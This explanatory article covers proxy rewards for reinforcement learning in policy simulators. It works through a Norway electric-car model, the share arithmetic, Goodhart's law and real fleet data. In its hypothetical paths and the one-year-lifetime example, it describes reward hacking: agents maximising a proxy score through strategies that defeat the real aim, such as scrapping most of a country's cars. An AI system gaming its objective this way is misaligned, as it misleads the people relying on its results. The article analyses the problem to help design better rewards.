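# Proxy rewards for reinforcement learning in policy simulators

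## What a policy simulator, a reward and a proxy are

A policy simulator is a computer model of a society, an economy or an epidemic in which people can test public policies before anyone has to live under them. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. In a policy simulator, the agent can search for policies by itself. For example, it sets a tax, the simulator computes the consequences, and a formula turns them into a number called the reward. The reward is usually a proxy, meaning that it stands in for what the people behind the project really want.

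### A car fleet as stocks and flows

One common way to build a policy simulator is system dynamics, which goes back to Jay Forrester's work on industrial firms in the 1950s. *SDGym* (Klu, Sethi and colleagues, 2023) presents a software library that turns system dynamics models into training environments for reinforcement learning. It uses the field's standard terms. A stock is an accumulated quantity, such as the number of cars in use. A flow is the rate at which a stock changes, such as the number of cars sold per year. The remaining variables are constants or intermediate formulas that connect the stocks to the flows.

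Take a country with 100,000 electric and 2 million petrol cars (all the figures in this example are invented). People buy 120,000 new cars a year, and at the current tax rates a quarter of them are electric. Cars last 20 years on average, so roughly a twentieth of each stock goes to scrap every year. The model's rule for each stock is simple bookkeeping:

stock next year = stock this year + inflow − outflow

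| | Electric | Petrol |
|---|---|---|
| In use at the start of the year | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Sold during the year | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| Scrapped during the year | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| In use at the end of the year | 125,000 | 1,990,000 |

Such models do more than bookkeeping because they include feedback, a chain of causes that leads back to its starting point. Scrapping is a balancing loop: the more petrol cars there are, the more are scrapped each year, which reduces the stock. If petrol sales stayed at 90,000 a year, the petrol stock would fall towards 1.8 million and settle there, because scrapping a twentieth of that stock each year would remove 90,000 cars. A reinforcing loop amplifies change: more electric cars make it worthwhile to build more charging stations, which persuade more buyers to go electric, so the stock of electric cars grows faster still. In a model with several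 loops of both kinds, a tax cut may do almost nothing for three years and a great deal in the fourth, and few people can foresee that from the equations.

Other simulators include integrated assessment models, which join a model of the economy to a simplified model of the climate, so that emissions warm the planet and the warming damages the economy. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) discusses two well-known ones, DICE and the regional model RICE. Epidemic models divide a population into groups such as the susceptible, the infected and the recovered, and compute how fast people move between them when, say, schools close. Agent-based economies simulate individual households and firms, each with its own rule of behaviour, and prices, employment and inequality result from their interactions.

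### Reinforcement learning on the fleet

Reinforcement learning divides a simulator run into time steps, such as years. At the start of each step, the agent reads the state, meaning the current values of the model's variables. In the fleet model, these include the two stocks.

The agent then sets its levers, the variables the designers let it change, such as the purchase tax on petrol cars. In SDGym, Klu and colleagues accept only constants as levers. They rule out flows and formulas because these make up the model's dynamics, and an agent that could overwrite them would be changing the system it is supposed to learn about.

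Next, the simulator advances one step to a new state, and the reward formula turns the result into a number. Suppose the reward is the rise in the electric share of the fleet, in percentage points. In the year shown above, the share rises from 4.76 to 5.91 percent, so the agent earns about 1.15. Then the next step begins. The full sequence of states and actions in one run is called a path, or trajectory.

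The agent's task is to maximise the cumulative reward over the whole path, and a large reward this year may cost it several later ones. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual definition of this total:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. A reward ten steps away is worth about 35 percent of the same reward now if γ = 0.9, and about 90 percent if γ = 0.99. The choice of γ matters a good deal for policies that cost money immediately and bring benefits decades later, as most climate policies do.

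The agent learns a strategy, a rule that gives a setting of the levers for each state. (The technical literature calls this rule a "policy", which is easily confused with public policy.) If the model or the strategy involves chance, the strategy's score is the average of G over the paths it can produce. Training involves running the simulator repeatedly, from dozens of times to millions, and shifting the strategy each time towards choices that led to higher totals. Many training methods use only the states, lever settings and rewards from these runs, without using the model's equations.

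### What a modeller can leave unsaid

People used system dynamics models for decades without defining a reward. A modeller changes a starting condition or a tax rate, runs the model over the whole period, looks at the curves and tries something else. Klu and colleagues note that this method does not require a precise objective. The modeller looks for stability and patterns of behaviour, and may even change the model's structure to test a hypothesis.

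A person using this method can try only a few combinations. One tax with five possible rates, reset every year for ten years, allows 5¹⁰ sequences, or nearly 9.8 million. The main attraction of reinforcement learning is that an agent can search a space this large and adjust its levers at every step in response to what has happened so far.

But the modeller who looks at curves also applies unwritten criteria, usually without noticing. Most people would immediately reject a run in which electric cars boom and petrol cars multiply as well, even if nobody had ever written down that petrol cars should not multiply. The agent optimises only the reward formula, so any judgement the modeller would have made by eye must be included in that formula to influence the result.

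This requirement predates reinforcement learning. Economists have long optimised integrated assessment models against a fixed utility function, and Rudd-Jones and colleagues point out that such a function can serve directly as a reward. They add that modellers have always chosen the target at their own discretion, and they list defining the reward among the field's open problems.

### From aim to strategy

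The people who commission a policy simulation start with an aim, such as having fewer petrol cars on the road. They choose an indicator, a measurable quantity that they take to show progress towards the aim. They or their programmers then write the indicator as a formula over the model's variables. This formula is the reward, and the agent learns a strategy that scores well on it. Part of the aim can be lost at each step, from choosing the indicator to learning the strategy.

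An indicator can improve without any progress toward the aim. In their demonstration, Klu and colleagues rewarded the electric share of the fleet. That share rises when a household replaces its petrol car with an electric one, but also when the household keeps the petrol car and buys an electric one.

Turning an indicator into a reward loses anything the model has no variable for. If the concern is air quality in city streets and the model only counts cars, no formula over its variables can distinguish a car parked in a rural garage from one idling outside a school. The reward formula can lose information too. One of the ready-made options in SDGym gives a reward of 1 if a variable has increased since the last step and 0 otherwise, so a rise of a hundredth of a point gets the same reward as a rise of ten points.

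Even with a perfect reward, an agent may not learn a good strategy. Training may stop too early, or the available policy levers may be too weak to reach the aim. The agent may also choose settings where the simulator's equations no longer describe the world well, such as a tax far above any in the data used to build it. Rudd-Jones and colleagues stress that a learned solution can only be as valid as the simulator it was trained in. Changing the reward can't fix this last problem, which requires a better simulator.

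Losses at the first two links make a reward a proxy. Karwowski and colleagues consider this normal, since it is impractical to write a reward that fully captures a complex real-world task. To study the problem in an experiment, researchers write a second function, the true reward, to represent the aim. They use it to judge the trained agent but keep it out of the training. When an agent scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true reward, researchers call this reward hacking, although "hacking" suggests an intention that the agent need not have.

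### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists and social scientists met the same difficulty with human institutions in the 1970s. The best-known statement of it came out of British monetary policy. Around 1970, the economist Charles Goodhart was asked at the Bank of England to find out whether the demand for money, meaning the amount people held, had a steady relation to incomes and interest rates. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the estimates looked quite stable, both for a narrow measure of money called M1 and for a broad one called £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main gauge. It also used the result to argue for abolishing direct limits on bank lending, because if the relation held, interest rates alone could control the money supply.

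The limits ended in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money grew far faster than the equation predicted, and it broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. The relation for M1 stayed stable. By 1974 a Bank paper, Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, had re-examined equations that an earlier Bank paper had described as accurate enough to guide policy. Goodhart's explanation for the breakdown is that the banks, now free to compete, made interest on deposits so much more attractive that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Critics blamed lax policy instead.

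Goodhart noticed a similar pattern abroad. The relations became unreliable in most developed countries in those years, but the worst breakdown was almost always in the measure the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. He joked about this in a paper for a July 1975 conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies that paper as the first to mention "Goodhart's Law". Goodhart (1984) reprinted it in *Problems of Monetary Management*, and most later authors cite the reprint.

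Goodhart's law is usually worded as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In a first-person text that a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He also concedes that the oil shock and the property boom would have weakened the relations somewhat anyway. The monetary episode is therefore thin evidence for a law, and it is suggestive mainly because the damage was worst in the measures the authorities had chosen.

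Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version. In *Improving ratings* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it reveals about any particular student.

The psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion independently and slightly earlier. His paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) goes back to a talk at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. Campbell's law is that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his cases was a school experiment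 in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores stopped measuring what the pupils knew, and the teaching got worse. He also cited Soviet factories, where a nail factory made its largest nails when the plan set a target by weight and its smallest when the plan counted items.

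### Why a simulator has the problem too

The bankers and the contractors all had something to gain, but nobody in the fleet model does. The simulated buyers follow the same equations whatever the reward is. Goodhart's law can apply to a simulator of this kind only if it also covers cases where nobody is responding to incentives.

An agent's search for a high score is enough to break the connection between the electric share of cars and the number of petrol cars. Suppose modellers have tried a few dozen moderate tax changes, and in every run the share rose while the number of petrol cars fell. The agent is not limited to moderate tax changes, so it may try making every car cheap, which increases the numbers of both electric and petrol cars. If the number of electric cars grows by a larger percentage, the share rises and the agent keeps the strategy. The share alone doesn't show whether there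 are more petrol cars, since half a million electric cars beside 2 million petrol cars make a share of 20 percent, and so do 750,000 beside 3 million. Karwowski and colleagues describe a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true objective over some range of strategies without being robustly aligned with it.

Incentives can still matter in simulators with several learning agents, such as the regions of a climate model that negotiate and trade with one another, because these agents adapt to each other's choices. They also matter if a government adopts a strategy from even the simplest fleet model, because real buyers, dealers and carmakers will respond to the new taxes in ways that the equations leave out.

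## The electric-car share as a reward in a model of Norway's car market

To demonstrate SDGym, Klu and colleagues took an existing model of Norway's car market, let a reinforcement learning agent adjust nine of its constants, and rewarded it for raising the electric share of the fleet. They also wanted fewer petrol cars, though the electric share can rise even while the number of petrol cars grows. Their paper reports no run in which this happened, but the reward is simple enough that we can work out by hand when it could.

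### The model and its forecast

The model comes from *Electric Vehicles Popularity in Norway* (Orliuk and Yermolova, 2019), a four-page conference paper by two students at the National University of Kyiv-Mohyla Academy. They asked why an oil-producing country supports electric cars and what its car market would look like in ten years.

Orliuk and Yermolova describe two main feedback loops. One is the reinforcing loop described earlier, between charging stations and sales of electric cars. The other is a balancing loop in which petrol cars use up oil reserves, so petrol becomes more expensive and petrol cars become less attractive. The model also includes taxes, car prices, the cost of electricity, car lifetimes and the worries of the oil industry. They compared the simulated fleet with figures from Statistics Norway and found the two close.

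In their forecast, the number of electric cars grows over the ten years but the number of petrol cars hardly falls, because many buyers will pay extra for a longer range and faster refuelling. They still considered the government's programme a success because Norway had reached its target of 50,000 electric cars earlier than expected.

In this forecast, the electric share rises while nearly all the petrol cars remain. If the model behaves as its creators expected, an agent in the SDGym experiment would receive a positive reward even if it changed none of the policy levers.

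### The reward and the training run

Klu and colleagues started from the objective of increasing the adoption of electric cars, in line with past Norwegian policy. They then refined it to the electric share of all cars. They call this refinement crucial, because in practice Klu and colleagues wanted more use of electric cars and, in their words, to "also decrease petrol cars". The formula is:

share = 100 × electric cars in use / (electric cars in use + petrol cars in use)

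The reward at each step is the rise in the electric-car share since the previous step. Without discounting, the rewards over a run therefore add up to the final share minus the starting share.

Each of SDGym's built-in rewards tracks a single variable of the model. The Norway model has one variable for electric cars in use and another for petrol cars in use, but none for the electric-car share, so Klu and colleagues had to write a custom function. SDGym can also reward a decrease in a variable, so a reward for reducing the number of petrol cars would not have needed one, but it would have left out the other half of the aim, which was to increase the use of electric cars.

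Before training, they ran the model without interventions in two simulation engines, PySD and BPTK-Py. The curves matched, and they picked PySD arbitrarily. PySD could not execute a random function in the model, so they replaced the function with a random constant.

They trained a D4PG (distributed distributional deterministic policy gradients) agent, which has two neural networks. One turns the current state into a setting for every lever. The other estimates the cumulative reward those settings will bring, as a set of possible totals with their probabilities. Training shifts the first network towards settings with higher estimated reward.

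The agent trained for 100 episodes, each a complete run of the simulator, with a discount factor of 0.99. Each run covered ten years in steps of 0.1 year, which makes 100 steps, although the paper gives 1,000. During training, the method adds random noise to the settings to make the agent explore. Every lever has a scale from −1 to 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.7, about a third of the full range, so the agent tried very different settings from the start. For the pre-tax price of an electric car, which could lie between 20,000 and 100,000, the standard deviation was 28,000.

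For comparison, Klu and colleagues ran an untrained agent with the same kind of network. They show the electric and petrol cars in use in a separate plot for each agent. They write that the trained agent did better, "albeit inconsistently given the length of training", and they expect more training and tuning to make it consistently better. They report no final share, number of cars or total reward in the text, so readers have to judge the size of the improvement from the curves.

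This is modest evidence, because an untrained network sets the levers more or less arbitrarily and so is easy to beat. Klu and colleagues also call the agent's changing interventions an improvement on those of human modellers, but they did not compare the agent's strategy with one that a human had chosen, or with levers fixed at sensible values for the whole ten years.

The paper demonstrates software, and the 2024 revision, for a system dynamics conference in Bergen, makes this more explicit than the 2023 version. The revision adds a warning that "the choice of actions and rewards is simplistic" and does not reflect practical use. It also adds that a practical application would need specialists in system dynamics, reinforcement learning and the subject itself to work together.

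### When the share rises

Other researchers have used the share as a target, so its arithmetic matters beyond the Norway model. *Carbon Neutrality*, a study of how to cut transport emissions in China, combines reinforcement learning with a global integrated assessment model to find ways of reaching a specific share of electric cars.

Let E be the number of electric cars in use and P the number of petrol cars. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by P gives:

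share = 100 × E / (E + P) = 100 × (E/P) / (E/P + 1)

The share depends only on the ratio E/P and rises with it, so the share goes up whenever E grows by a larger percentage than P, even if P grows too. Suppose a country has 100,000 electric and 2 million petrol cars. If the number of electric cars doubles, the share rises as long as the number of petrol cars less than doubles, so the agent would earn a positive reward even if the country added 1.9 million petrol cars.

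The share also responds much more strongly to electric cars than to petrol cars while electric cars are rare. For small changes, calculus gives these effects, in percentage points:

one more electric car: + 100 × P / (E + P)²

one petrol car fewer: + 100 × E / (E + P)²

Adding an electric car thus raises the share P/E times as much as removing a petrol car does. In the country above, where P/E is 20, adding 10,000 electric cars raises the share by about 0.45 percentage points, and removing 10,000 petrol cars raises it by about 0.02. A measure that added 19 petrol cars for every electric one would still raise the share slightly.

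The imbalance shrinks as the electric fleet grows. When half of all cars are electric, adding an electric car and removing a petrol car have the same effect on the share, and above half, removing a petrol car has a larger effect. But an agent that starts with a small electric fleet earns its first rewards when the imbalance is greatest.

### Four fleets compared

Four hypothetical paths illustrate this over a whole run. All start with 100,000 electric and 2 million petrol cars, so the electric share is 4.8 percent. On path A, electric cars replace 500,000 petrol cars. On path B, people buy 900,000 additional electric cars, and the petrol fleet grows by 100,000. On path C, the petrol fleet shrinks by 600,000 and the electric fleet stays the same. On path D, neither fleet changes.

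| Path | Electric cars at the end (millions) | Petrol cars at the end (millions) | Final share (percent) | Total reward, undiscounted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (replacement) | 0.6 | 1.5 | 28.6 | 23.8 |
| B (addition) | 1.0 | 2.1 | 32.3 | 27.5 |
| C (fewer cars) | 0.1 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| D (no change) | 0.1 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 0 |

Path B earns the highest reward and ends with the most petrol cars. Path A is the only one that achieves both parts of the stated aim, more electric cars and fewer petrol cars, but it earns the second-highest reward. Path C removes more petrol cars than any other path but earns less than a tenth of B's reward.

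Path B would still have scored higher than path A if it had ended with almost 2.5 million petrol cars, a quarter more than at the start. To match B's share by removing petrol cars alone, path C would have had to cut the petrol fleet from 2 million to 210,000.

Still, the share is a better reward than the number of electric cars, the objective Klu and colleagues started from. B adds 900,000 electric cars and A adds 500,000, so B leads by 80 percent on the number. Its lead on the share is only about 15 percent, because the petrol cars in the denominator lower its score. This correction is in the right direction but too small to rank A first.

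In one important case, the share and the number of petrol cars agree exactly. Suppose the total fleet always has N cars. Then E = N − P, and the formula becomes:

share = 100 × (N − P) / N = 100 − 100 × P/N

This is a straight line that falls as P rises, so a higher share always means fewer petrol cars. The total is 2.1 million on both A and D, so each percentage point equals 21,000 petrol cars. A's gain of 23.8 points matches the half million petrol cars that disappeared.

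If the total can change, the number of petrol cars depends on two things, the share and the size of the fleet:

P = N × (100 − share) / 100

On path B, petrol cars fall from 95.2 to 67.7 percent of the fleet, but the fleet grows from 2.1 to 3.1 million cars, so there are 5 percent more petrol cars than before. Reading a rising electric-car share as a sign of fewer petrol cars assumes that electric cars replace petrol cars and that the fleet does not grow much. The reward does not enforce this assumption. It may be reasonable for a particular country, but real fleet figures have to support it.

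### The nine levers

Whether an agent would end up on something like path B also depends on its levers. Klu and colleagues chose theirs with a simplified version of Loops that Matter, a method for finding the feedback loops that drive a model's behaviour. They looked for variables with an indirect effect on the use of electric and petrol cars. They then assigned types and limits that would let them test SDGym's main features, which helps to explain why some levers are lists of fixed options and others are continuous ranges. Their paper gives the settings in the second column below:

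| Lever | Permitted settings | Who decides this in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Average car lifetime | 1, 3, 5, 7, 10 or 15 | Owners and carmakers |
| Kilometres per battery charge | 10 to 1,000 | Carmakers |
| Kilowatt-hours per battery | 10 to 100 | Carmakers |
| Electricity price | 1 to 10 | Markets, partly governments |
| Price of an electric car without taxes | 20,000 to 100,000 | Carmakers and dealers |
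| Price of a petrol car without taxes | 10,000 to 70,000 | Carmakers and dealers |
| Value added tax | 15, 30, 44 or 50 percent | Government |
| Government policy on taxes | 0 to 1 | Government |
| Oil industry capacity | whole numbers from 1,000,000 to 2,000,000 | Oil companies, partly governments |

Only the two tax levers are clearly ones a government can set. It can influence some of the others, for example by taxing electricity or licensing oil fields, but it cannot decide that a battery will last 1,000 kilometres from next month, or that the average car will last three years.

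These levers make path B less likely than the algebra alone might suggest. The agent can set the pre-tax prices of electric and petrol cars separately, so it can make electric cars as cheap as possible and petrol cars as expensive as possible. Both changes should raise the share. It has no reason to make petrol cars cheaper, because that would lower its reward. Path B is a greater danger when one lever, such as a single purchase tax, affects both kinds of car.

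With the nine levers above, the more likely problem is that the agent gets a high score with settings that nobody could bring about or afford. The reward depends only on the two car counts, so it doesn't penalize impractical or expensive settings. For example, the agent can halve the price of electric cars without anyone having to pay the difference.

In reality, such measures are expensive. *Simulating the effects of tax exemptions for plug-in electric vehicles in Norway* calls the country's exemptions unsustainable because the loss of tax revenue grows with the number of electric cars. It looks for ways to phase the exemptions out without holding back zero-emission cars too much. Another system dynamics study, *When is the right time for Norway to start taxing electric vehicles*, compares tax scenarios by market share, avoided carbon emissions and government spending. The SDGym reward would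 score an agent only on market share, or on something close to it.

*Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Solar PV Policy Design under Uncertainty* (Faiud, Shianifar and colleagues, 2026), a study of solar panels on Irish dairy farms, shows how an experiment can include such costs. Its agent controls three kinds of support that governments already use: a grant for up to 60 percent of the cost, a subsidised loan at 0 to 8 percent interest, and a guaranteed price for the electricity that farms sell. The researchers based the limits on existing and plausible support schemes. The reward counts new adopters, then subtracts public spending and a penalty for abrupt policy changes.

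The cost term made a large difference. When Faiud and colleagues gave spending a low weight, their highest-adoption strategy reached about 4,145 farms for €41.7 million. When they made the weight four times as high, their cheapest strategy reached 2,682 farms for €7.3 million. The extra 1,463 farms cost about €23,600 each, compared with an average of €2,700 under the cheap strategy. The reward in the SDGym experiment would score the expensive strategy higher because it would count only adoption.

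Their evidence is also stronger than SDGym's. They trained each strategy for a million steps with five random seeds and tested it on 300 new runs. The SDGym agent trained for 10,000 steps, or 100,000 if each episode really had 1,000 steps.

### What an agent could do with a one-year car

An agent may well push its levers to their limits. In a strategy that Faiud and colleagues call balanced, the grant and the electricity price both ended at their upper limits and the loan rate fell towards zero, even though the reward penalised public spending. The SDGym experiment had no such penalty, and one of its limits was an average car lifetime of one year.

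Extreme settings can put a model into nonsensical states. Klu and colleagues note that a stock in the Norway model can become negative if someone enters invalid values. BPTK-Py had no support for keeping stocks at zero or above, although the training used the other engine, PySD. Such an error would produce a high reward under the share formula, since 200,000 electric cars and minus 50,000 petrol cars make a share of 133 percent.

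The Norway model permits a one-year lifetime, so no error is needed. If it scraps cars like the simple fleet introduced earlier, the fraction of each stock scrapped per year is one divided by the average lifetime. Scrapping then removes the same percentage of electric and petrol cars, so it doesn't change the electric share by itself. But a shorter lifetime clears the old fleet sooner, so the mix of cars on the road soon matches the mix of new cars sold. In the simple fleet, people buy 30,000 electric and 90,000 petrol cars a year. The share therefore moves towards 25 percent whatever the lifetime is, and a shorter lifetime gets it there faster.

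The table compares the results of the longest and shortest lifetimes the SDGym agent could choose. Both runs start with 100,000 electric and 2 million petrol cars and cover five years in steps of 0.1 year.

| Average lifetime | Electric cars | Petrol cars | Share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 199,500 | 1,815,200 | 9.9 |
| 1 year | 30,400 | 99,800 | 23.3 |

Setting the car lifetime to one year more than doubles the final electric-car share, so an agent that maximises the share would choose it. But 94 percent of the country's cars disappear, including more than two thirds of the electric ones, and the share rises because the petrol fleet shrinks even faster. Rewarding a reduction in petrol cars would not solve this problem, since the one-year lifetime also does extremely well by that measure. Either the agent has to be prevented from changing the car lifetime, or the reward has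 to include the harm to people who lose their cars.

The calculation assumes that sales stay at 120,000 a year. If households instead replaced every scrapped car, the fleet would remain at 2.1 million, but they would have to buy about 2.1 million new cars a year. With a quarter of sales still electric, the electric-car share would reach almost 25 percent in five years and the number of petrol cars would fall by more than 400,000. This would advance both parts of the stated aim, but the reward would not include the cost of building and buying more than 10 million cars.

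The other levers would make a short lifetime even more attractive to the agent. If it used car prices to raise the electric share of sales to 90 percent, and households replaced every scrapped car, the electric share of the fleet after five years would be close to 90 percent with a one-year lifetime, compared with 29 percent with a 15-year lifetime.

Training was noisy enough that the SDGym agent almost certainly tried a one-year lifetime at some point. Klu and colleagues plot the resulting numbers of cars but do not report the lever settings, so it is unclear whether the trained strategy used that setting.

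## Stating the aim and testing the indicator against real fleets

"Fewer petrol cars" can be an aim in itself or a step towards something else, such as lower carbon emissions or cleaner city air. Whoever specifies a reward has to decide which it is first, because the right indicator depends on the aim. It helps to write the aim as a sentence with a quantity, a place and a date, for example "cars in Norway should emit half as much carbon dioxide in 2035 as in 2020", and then to list every measurable step between the indicator and that aim.

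### The chain from sales to emissions

If the aim is lower emissions, the chain for the car example looks like this:

share of new sales → share of cars in use → number of cars that burn fuel → distance they drive → fuel they burn → carbon dioxide they emit

Two questions apply to every link: what could make the earlier quantity improve while the later one doesn't, and does the simulator contain the later quantity?

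The link from new sales to cars in use breaks, at least for a while, when old cars stay on the road. The other links follow from a multiplication:

emissions = cars in use × fraction that burn fuel × kilometres per car × litres per kilometre × kilograms of carbon dioxide per litre

A higher electric share lowers only the second factor. Meanwhile, households may buy more cars, drive further or choose heavier petrol models. The agent will use a lever that raises the share even if it also raises one of these other factors. It therefore helps to list which factors each lever can change. In the SDGym experiment, for instance, value added tax could plausibly change the number of cars people buy as well as the mix.

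### What happened to Norway's petrol and diesel cars

Norway has more electric cars per head than any other country, so it is the best place to test the early links. In the first quarter of 2026, 97.9 percent of new cars there were electric, according to *Bilkvartalet 1.kvartal 2026 del 1* (2026), a market review by OFV, the country's road traffic information body. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Elbilen er ikke lenger et storbyfenomen* (2026) gives 97.6 percent for the first half of the year. In the same article, OFV's director, Geir Inge Stokke, said that seven in ten cars in use still ran on petrol or diesel. That figure must include hybrids, and it is a little high, because Norway had just passed a million electric cars in a fleet of 2.9 million, which means about two in three cars still burned fuel.

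The gap between sales and cars in use is wide because cars last a long time. Statistics Norway's *Registered vehicles* shows that owners scrapped about 79,000 private cars in 2025, down from about 121,000 in 2016. The cars scrapped in 2025 made up 2.7 percent of the total and were 19 years old on average. A reward for the share of new sales could increase very little in Norway today, because that share can rise by only two more points, even though two million cars still burn fuel.

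That number has fallen a good deal, though. The table compares the 2025 counts with those in Statistics Norway's *Registered vehicles* (2025) and with older counts calculated from the percentages in Statistics Norway's *Almost 100 000 electric passenger cars* (2017).

| Cars in use at the end of the year (thousands, rounded) | 2016 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 1,196 | 716 | 678 |
| Diesel | 1,278 | 1,014 | 950 |
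| Hybrid and other | 92 | 370 | 371 |
| Electric | 98 | 789 | 945 |
| All | 2,663 | 2,889 | 2,944 |

Between 2016 and 2025, the number of petrol cars fell by 43 percent and the number of diesel cars by 26 percent, a combined drop of about 846,000 cars. But hybrids also burn fuel, and their number quadrupled. If we include them, the fuel-burning fleet shrank by about 566,000 cars, or 22 percent. The true fall was slightly larger, because the later counts include some vehicles that Statistics Norway used to list separately. In 2025 alone, the fuel-burning fleet shrank by about 101,000. At that pace, the remaining two million would take another 20 years to disappear.

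So the electric share went together with the aim in the long run. But that is not enough for a reward, because the agent uses it to compare strategies, and a strategy with a higher reward should also be better for the aim. A yearly series provides a rough test. *Bilåret 2025* (Stokke, 2026) gives the number of electric cars and the total fleet for every year from 2019. The middle column below shows what the SDGym reward would have been in each year.

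| Year | Electric share of new cars (percent) | Rise in electric share of cars in use (points) | Change in electric cars | Change in all other cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 54.3 | 2.7 | +80,000 | −22,000 |
| 2021 | 64.5 | 3.9 | +121,000 | −53,000 |
| 2022 | 79.3 | 4.6 | +138,000 | −110,000 |
| 2023 | 82.4 | 3.4 | +91,000 | −117,000 |
| 2024 | 88.9 | 3.2 | +92,000 | −91,000 |
| 2025 | 95.9 | 5.1 | +164,000 | −107,000 |

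The share rose and the number of other cars fell in every year, so the reward had the right sign, but it ranked the years badly. The number of fuel-burning cars fell most in 2023, which ranks only fourth by reward. The reward was higher in 2021, when the number fell by less than half as much. Comparing years is different from comparing strategies, and the pandemic and tax changes also affected car sales in this period. Still, the ranking was bad for the reason the algebra predicts: the total fleet grew in some years and shrank in others.

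From 2019 to 2025, the share rose by 23 points. If the fleet had stayed the same size, that would have meant about 625,000 fewer fuel-burning cars. The actual fall was about 501,000, so judging the change by the share alone would have overestimated it by a quarter. Stokke's totals differ a little from the official ones, but the trend is the same. In the five years after the end-of-2020 count in Statistics Norway (2021), the number of fuel-burning cars fell by 484,000 in the official figures and by 479,000 in Stokke's.

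### A year when both fleets grew

Earlier, in 2015, even the sign was wrong, because the electric share of Norway's fleet rose while the number of cars that burned fuel also rose, by about 23,000. Statistics Norway's *Increasing stock of diesel passenger cars* (2016) reports that the number of electric cars rose from 38,600 to 69,100 that year, and their share of the fleet went from about 1.5 to 2.6 percent. The number of petrol cars fell by 2.5 percent, or roughly 33,000, but the number of diesel cars rose by 4.8 percent, or roughly 57,000.

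This is a real and much milder version of path B, where both fleets grew. The SDGym reward for it would have been positive.

It also shows why the wording of the aim matters. A modeller who counted only electric and petrol cars, as the SDGym reward does, would have reported success on both parts of the aim in 2015. Germany switched the other way. Between 2015 and 2019, diesel's share of new cars there fell from 46 to 33 percent and petrol's rose from 52 to 60 percent, according to Alberini and Vance (2023), in *Competing Forces in the German New Car Market*. The average emission rate of new cars fell until October 2015 and then began to rise. A reward meant to lower emissions should count all cars that burn fuel, while one meant to make city air cleaner may need to count diesel cars separately.

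### Replacement or addition

In Norway, the number of other cars fell by 73 for every 100 electric cars added between 2019 and 2025. In Denmark, it fell by 74 per 100 in the year to January 2026. Statistics Denmark's *Elbilerne nærmer sig dieselbilerne* (2026) reports 198,100 more electric cars, 83,200 fewer petrol cars and 63,400 fewer diesel cars over that year.

Fleet totals can't show that a quarter of the electric cars were additional cars, because fleets also grow when the population grows or people get richer. Norway's fleet was growing long before electric cars mattered, by 12 percent between 2011 and 2016 alone. From 2019 to 2025, during the electric boom, it grew by only about 7 percent. This counts against the idea that electric cars caused a surge in car ownership, although many other things changed as well.

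To tell whether electric cars replace other cars or add to them, researchers need to know what households would have done without the electric car. They could follow households and record whether each sold or scrapped a car after buying an electric one. They would also need a comparison group, such as similar households that faced higher prices or tolls.

*Simulating the effects of tax exemptions for plug-in electric vehicles in Norway* found that exempting electric cars from taxes, tolls and parking charges in the greater Oslo area cut emissions substantially but also increased car traffic and congestion. This is some evidence of a side effect that matters if the aim is to reduce traffic, since electric cars emit no exhaust but still take up road space.

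A simulator's assumptions can settle the question without anyone noticing. SERAPIS, the stock-and-flow model behind the tax exemption study, computes the number of new cars each year as the number scrapped plus a growth figure that the modellers choose in advance. A formula then divides the new cars between petrol or diesel, plug-in hybrid and electric, based on price, running costs, range and other factors. A tax cut can change the mix but not the size of the fleet, so an agent trained in SERAPIS could not produce path B. A modeller who compared thousands of its runs would find that the electric share and the number of fuel-burning cars always agreed, apart from the hybrids, but this would not be evidence about real households because it follows from the model's assumptions.

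The remedy is to check the equation for the total number of cars before looking at any results. If the total is set outside the simulator, only evidence from outside the simulator can test the link from share to number.

### Distance, fuel and emissions

Emissions depend on how far cars are driven, so the number of petrol and diesel cars is itself a proxy. In 2017 the average Norwegian diesel car covered about 15,100 kilometres and the average petrol car about 9,100, according to Statistics Norway's *Strong growth in driving with electric cars and hybrids*. Taking an average diesel car off the road therefore removed about two thirds more driving than taking off an average petrol car. The count can overstate or understate progress. For example, if a household keeps its petrol car but drives its electric one nearly everywhere, emissions fall but the count stays the same.

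In the same statistics, electric cars drove 481 million kilometres more in 2017 than in 2016, but petrol, diesel and hybrid cars together drove only 159 million kilometres less, because total driving went up. These figures are old, from a time when electric cars accounted for only 5 percent of driving, and they don't show whether electric cars caused the extra traffic. In neighbouring Sweden, the transport statistics agency Trafikanalys (2026) found that plug-in hybrids and electric cars drove furthest in 2025, while petrol and diesel cars still accounted for 71 percent of all car kilometres.

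Plug-in hybrids complicate the link between distance and fuel use. They have both a rechargeable battery and a petrol engine, so how much petrol they use depends largely on how often their owners charge them. The International Energy Agency estimates that they emit about half as much carbon per kilometre as a petrol car. Our World in Data's *Tracking global data on electric vehicles* (2024) quotes this figure but warns that the uncertainties are large.

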